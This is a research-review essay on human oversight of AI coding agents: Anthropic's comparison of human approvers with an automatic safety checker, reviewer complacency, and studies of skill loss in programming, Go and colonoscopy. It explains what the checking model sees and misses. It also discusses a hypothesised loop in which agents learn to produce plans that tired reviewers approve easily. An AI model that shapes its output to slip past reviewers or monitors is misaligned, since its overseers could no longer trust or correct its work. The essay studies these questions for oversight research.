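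Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The testers may have been less careful than people are in their own jobs, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, so they may have concentrated on the coding. The decline after 50 requests might also reflect differences between the people or tasks in long and short sessions. Still, 13.6% is so low that these explanations would have to account for a large part of the result before anyone could rely on permission requests as a safeguard.

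In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic designed the study, sells auto mode as the alternative to manual approval, and benefits commercially when agents run longer without stopping. Its figures from real sessions also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own modes and another AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

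The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, a restriction Seifert and Hutchins would have recognised. The agent therefore cannot use explanations to persuade the model to approve something, and the model's judgement is more independent than that of a person who has just read the agent's account.

But the model looks for dangerous actions, which are only a small part of what can go wrong. It would have had no reason to block an agent that averaged the data from one fly instead of all of them. When operators approved each step, the requests showed them at least some of the agent's work. With auto mode, operators who do not choose to look may see only the result.

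### Complacency or sensible delegation

People who watch agents less may have become inattentive, or they may have learned what needs their attention. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they did object when they had something substantial to judge. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Anthropic employees stepped in 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

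Not reading requests can also be reasonable. Suppose one request in 1,000 would do damage, and careful reading takes 15 seconds per request and catches 80% of the harmful ones. Reading 1,000 requests takes just over four hours, so preventing one accident takes about five hours of reading. That is too long if the agent works on a copy that the team can restore in a minute, but worthwhile if the accident would erase a customer database.

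Delegation is the better choice only if people return to careful reading when the stakes rise, and here the evidence for complacency is stronger. Most of the testers approved a command that was clearly dangerous. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described clicking through requests because the requests were familiar or a deadline was close, and neither makes a request safer. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

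Both readings are probably right about different parts of the work. For routine commands in a protected environment, delegation looks sensible, and an automatic check seems to do the job better than a tired person. No comparable check is in general use for errors of method or misunderstandings of the task, so fewer interruptions could mean either that the agent makes fewer of these mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. To find out which, someone would have to review a random sample of finished runs and count the errors nobody caught. The 13.6% figure is the closest available measure, but it covers only one kind of error.

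### Colleagues who never saw the run

Nearly all of this evidence is about operators. The interviewers recruited people who use agents themselves, and Anthropic's logs record what the operator types. Neither method would capture a teammate who depended on an agent's result without knowing an agent had been used.

Code reviews offer an indirect view, since the reviewer is often a colleague. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others in which pull requests that people wrote with AI received fewer comments and reviews than those people wrote alone, and were merged faster. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as people used the agents for longer, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. This could be the same loss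 of attention as with permission requests, but the code may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned to ask for smaller changes that needed less discussion.

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed a developer who read and approved every line an agent wrote, because colleagues had to decide in meetings how to connect their own systems to the code and relied on the developer to know exactly how it worked. The developer was their only source of information about the run, so they would have lost that information if the developer had stopped paying attention.

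When colleagues ask questions, an operator who read only the plan and the test results cannot explain much more than those contain. None of these studies counted how often operators could not answer a colleague's question.

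## Studies of learning and skill loss when AI does the work

An operator who can't answer a colleague's question about an agent's work may never have learned the answer. The novices Hutchins studied learned from mistakes and corrections that happened around them, while most trainees in robotic surgery watched skilled work on a screen and learned too little from it. Those workplaces differed in many ways, but researchers can isolate the effect of AI by giving people the same task with and without it, then testing everyone unaided.

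### Learning an unfamiliar library

As part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. All of them wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for asynchronous programs, which work on one task while another is waiting. Everyone had the instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request.

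Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They knew a quiz would follow but were told to work as fast as possible. The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and nobody could use AI for it. Shen and Tamkin did not test code writing, partly because they expect remembering exact commands to matter less as AI writes more code.

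According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size is 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had worked without AI would have the higher score about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is wide, running from roughly 0.2 (a small effect) to 1.3 (a very large one).

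The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). But everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by running into errors and fixing them. The median participant in that group met three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors were typing mistakes, but others concerned the ideas in the quiz. In Trio, for example, a command to pause works only if the programmer puts "await" before it. Otherwise the program carries on without pausing, and Python prints a warning that something was never awaited. A participant who sees the warning has to find out what "await" does, while someone whose assistant wrote the line correctly may never notice the word.

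The quiz results fit this explanation. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding bugs and smallest on questions about reading code, which both groups had done. But Shen and Tamkin did not control who encountered errors, so some participants may have encountered more of them simply because they wrote more of the code themselves.

In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite a warning. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings. A final pilot with 20 people had found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in the main study. They had allowed for the pilot exaggerating the gap when they chose the main study's sample size.

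### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they used the assistant:

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
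| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. The loss was therefore concentrated in half of the AI group, and hardly anyone in the AI group scored near its average of 50%.

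People who had the AI write everything scored 39% on the quiz, while people who had it write the code and then asked questions scored 86%. The two groups worked in almost the same way until the code was finished. If the questions made the difference, a developer could let AI write the code and still learn from it by spending a few extra minutes. However, the comparison involves six people, and they chose their own methods. Someone who already half understood asynchronous programming would find it easier to think of a good question and would also do better on the quiz. Anthropic therefore does not claim that these ways of using AI caused the scores.

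The people who relied on the AI for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest. They stayed active, sending between 5 and 15 requests, but they gave the AI the part of the work that seems to have taught the other group most. The nine people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as the nine who pasted it.

### Paid to ship, not to learn

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke considers it obvious that people learn less when AI writes the code, but he disputes an Anthropic-funded study's conclusion that AI saved no time. By his count, half of the AI group spent their time retyping code, and the others were 25% faster. The half he counts as retyping includes four people who mixed typing and pasting. He also wonders why the study used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than others available at the time.

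His more interesting argument is that employers pay engineers to deliver working software. If AI lets engineers complete more tasks, they may learn more in total despite learning less from each. He supposes that a developer learns 75% as much per task, so completing a third more tasks would make up the difference.

The trial allows a rough check of learning per minute. The people who had the AI write everything scored 39% after 19.5 minutes, or 2.0 percentage points per minute. Shen and Tamkin report that the group without AI scored 67% after 23 minutes, or 2.9 points per minute. The delegators learned less per minute as well as per task. The comparison is biased in their favor, because some of everyone's points came from guessing or earlier knowledge. A current agent could finish both tasks in a minute or two and leave time for dozens more, but Goedecke's argument leaves open whether a person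 learns anything from dozens of tasks they barely look at.

His argument about motives is stronger. Participants received a flat $150, had instructions to hurry, and would never need Trio again. A developer who has to maintain the code next month has more reason to ask questions.

### An agent instead of a chat assistant

Shen and Tamkin expected a larger loss with agents than with chat assistants, because working out what to ask a chat assistant takes some thought. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) has since compared an agent with a chatbot directly. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half had a coding agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five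 lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

After up to 50 minutes, the students answered twelve unannounced questions about their own code without looking at it. They had to recall which functions it contained, for example, or say what would happen if a given line changed. Students who used an agent had built more accurate games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions.

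The agent showed each edit as a comparison of old and new code, which the student could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. These students had a wider horizon of observation than the operators of many commercial agents, but they still understood their programs less well than people who had written the code themselves.

Students' understanding varied with how they reviewed the edits. Those who let edits through by typing their next request answered 62% of the questions correctly, those who accepted all changes with one click answered 66%, and those who accepted changes file by file answered 78%. The last group had only seven people and had also done better on a test of programming knowledge beforehand. It still scored below the average of the chatbot users.

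All the students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Agent users did slightly better because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, agent users did worse. This adjustment is questionable because a chatbot user who built a good game in the first round was probably a strong programmer, while an agent user needed no particular skill to do so. A short test of background knowledge only partly corrects for this difference. The agent users also had a five-minute warm-up with the chatbot, while the others had been using it for most of an hour.

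Students who knew more about programming built better games with the chatbot, but with the agent everyone's game was about equally good. Even with the agent, the more knowledgeable students understood their code better. A colleague who sees only the finished program therefore can't tell whether its author could explain or repair it.

### Longer than one session

Few experiments with AI run for more than an hour or two, and a quiz given minutes after a task cannot measure what people will know in a year. Some experiments go beyond a single session. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions. Those who used it without safeguards for learning scored 17% lower on later exams taken without AI.

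Safeguards seem to help limit skill loss. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants that hold back answers can prevent it, but researchers have not yet shown that these assistants leave people better off than no AI at all. The paper's own experiment left the assistant unchanged and gave people feedback on how much they were relying on it. On a test without AI, their scores came close to those of people who had never had the assistant.

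In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles first with a simulated assistant and then without it. When the penalty for asking for help was smaller, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. This was partly because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask. In the study's statistical model, later skill was more strongly linked to how much reasoning people still did themselves than to how often they asked for help, which is consistent with the differences among Shen and Tamkin's participants.

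*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) has the longest follow-up of these studies but the weakest measure of skill. It surveyed people in three waves. The share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, and participants' confidence in checking answers fell even on simple problems. The paper treats this fall as erosion of skill, but it measured confidence, which may have fallen because people learned how easy it is to miss an AI's mistakes.

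### Whether seeing the AI's working helps

The strongest evidence that people can learn from watching an AI comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Professionals could study its moves but had to guess at the reasons for them. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, displayed its candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the moves it predicted would follow.

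Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the interval between the two to separate learning from moves and learning from analysis. They collected 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020 and had Leela Zero judge each one:

gap = chance of winning after the program's preferred move − chance of winning after the player's actual move

If the program's choice would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 51%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average gap was 3.5 points. Players do not have a program to help them in official matches, so a shrinking gap means they are playing better on their own.

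The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo but shrank clearly after Leela Zero, mostly in each player's first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues also used military service as a natural experiment, since Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months and some players lost access to the programs during that time. Only players with access improved.

One would expect this if people learn more from a trace than from a result. AlphaGo's published games resemble a finished code change, while Leela Zero's display also showed options it did not choose, which an ordinary coding agent rarely records.

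The two programs also differed in access, since anyone could run Leela Zero at home and ask it about any position, including those from a game they had just lost. A discussion on Karlsson's blog suggests that the open programs may have helped by allowing so much practice rather than by revealing their reasoning. Military service took away both the practice and the displayed reasoning, so it cannot show which one helped. A program that answered any query with a single move and no analysis would have separated the two effects.

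Some of the improvement could also be memorisation. Players improved in the opening, where positions recur from game to game, but not between their 51st and 140th moves, where positions do not recur. Shin et al. (2023) later found that professionals played more previously unseen moves after the arrival of superhuman programs, and that these moves became associated with better decisions. That seems like more than imitation, although a move new to human games may still have come from a program.

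The students with the coding agent had something like Leela Zero's display but learned less than people who wrote their own code, probably because they used it differently from a Go professional. A professional has to play the next match alone and studies the analysis for hours, whereas the students wanted a working game. One remarked, "I didn't have to think at all". A commenter on Karlsson's blog describes how the professional Michael Redmond closely studies the variations a program suggests and relates them to similar positions from his own experience.

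Asking for explanations does not guarantee learning either. The high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's study asked for them, but in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for the nine who had translated the requirements into programming terms themselves. Six students are too few to show that explanations do harm, but the result makes it less likely that an "explain" button would solve the problem.

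### Doctors who already had the skill

Everyone in the coding experiments was learning something new. The best-known evidence on whether people lose abilities they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

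Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Zhou (2025) gives the details in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's review. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years of experience, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

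There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The patients in the two periods differed in sex and in the use of sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences but did not assign patients to the periods at random, so others may remain. They also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how much they see. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071), and advanced adenomas did not become rarer in the records. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers these last two results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

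A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the question with a different design, following 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require laboratory analysis.

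| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4%, while still using AI on other patients |
| 6 experienced, Norway (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, with AI removed |
| 7 less experienced, Norway (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, with AI removed |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better after AI than before it, so their gain was temporary. The experienced doctors barely changed in any phase.

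Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, and may have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, so any such habit may have worn off. If so, the Polish result reflects a lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. Both groups cite a study that found doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the video when AI was marking it.

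The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. These doctors had also gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, so a lack of improvement could hide some harm, though earlier research suggests detection levels off soon after initial training.

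There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but they followed only six doctors. Budzyń and colleagues call their Polish study hypothesis-generating. They and their critics wanted proper trials, and Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, later co-wrote the Norwegian study.

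### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over in the rare cases that the machine can't handle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

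1. Agents make mistakes that neither testing before release nor checking the output will reliably catch, so people have to oversee the work while it is going on.
2. Oversight requires skill in the task, attention, and a current picture of what the agent is doing.
3. People who let a machine do the work practise less and lose track of it, so these capacities weaken.
4. Overseers with weakened capacities approve more with less thought.
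5. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, so agents may come to produce whatever people approve easily, such as confident plans that are pleasant to skim.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Oversight is justified, but not all of it has to happen while the agent is running. In the experiments with diagrams and debuggers, people found errors after an agent had finished, so some of the pressure on the overseer's attention is avoidable.

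The evidence supports some parts of the claim about weakening capacities better than others. Controlled experiments with programmers provide good evidence that learners gain less skill when AI does the work. Balepur and colleagues found that people also know less about a particular piece of work when an agent did it for them, which can happen without any loss of general ability. The claim that experienced people lose existing skills rests mainly on the Polish study. The Norwegian study did not find such a loss, and the Go professionals became better at playing unaided.

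Weaker learning may be a serious problem for overseeing agents, even without skill loss. Shen and Tamkin found their largest gap in debugging, the skill a reviewer of an agent's code needs most. If the juniors of 2026 don't acquire it, a team could run short of qualified reviewers ten years later even if its seniors have forgotten nothing.

Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often later in a session than early on. Fatigue or habit could cause such a decline within an hour, and a break might reverse it. The decline therefore supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern about careless approval but does not show that the testers had lost any skill.

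The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential failure and cite evidence that people prefer models that flatter them, but they do not report a case of an agent learning to exploit tired reviewers. To observe the loop, a developer would have to compare approval ratings from alert and tired reviewers and check what the model learned from each set.

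They also blame the wrong activity in their slogan. Handing over the work seems to cause the harm, and careful checking seems to make up for part of it. Almost all the evidence concerns people who handed work over, and those who oversaw it most closely did best. The students who accepted edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them without checking, and on the ship, catching someone else's mistake was one way to learn.

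Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise each step of a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for habits to catch up. These are reasons adapting could be harder, but they don't show that people fail to adapt, and much of the evidence here is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better displays would solve the problem, but argue that a display can't help a reviewer who is exhausted or never learned the task.

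### Old skills or different ones

A more basic objection is that people may not need the skills they are losing. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They write that when a tool reliably finds polyps, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They compare this to calculators and autopilots.

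If using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, its overall benefit depends on how often the tool is available. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 percentage points. If this gain is real and unaided performance also drops by 6 points, as in Poland, a clinic would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that using AI may also have weakened the doctors in the trials' comparison groups. If those doctors had lost the same 6 points, the true gain would be only 2, and the clinic would need to use AI in more than 75% of examinations to find more adenomas overall.

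These calculations assume that the tool's mistakes are no worse than the doctor's. In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov write that AI may not help doctors find serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. They worry that trainees who learn to look for the tool's marks will never develop a systematic search of their own, and so will miss what the tool misses.

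In programming, Shen and Tamkin concede part of the objection by leaving code writing out of their quiz. Working with agents also takes its own skills, which people can learn. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people took a course on using Claude Code and rated their abilities before and after on a five-point scale. The average rose from 2.97 to 3.81. The gain was smaller for the skill closest to oversight, noticing and correcting an agent that had gone off track, which rose from 3.04 to 3.67. People felt more able after the course, but nobody tested whether they were.

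The skills people needed before agents still seem to matter for understanding what an agent has produced. Balepur and colleagues found that students' knowledge of ordinary programming predicted how well they understood their code, even when the agent had written it. In the biology laboratory, the quick check on the fruit flies' legs depended on knowing how flies walk, which a course on agents would not teach.

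Van de Sande and colleagues think doctors need to keep the old skill, because someone has to notice when the tool misleads them. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular periods with it switched off. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for people who oversee agents. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, but warn that employers could misuse the results to judge staff. Neither group specifies how much unaided work a person needs to stay competent. For a developer whose agent does nearly all the coding, that amount would determine whether regular unaided work is practical.
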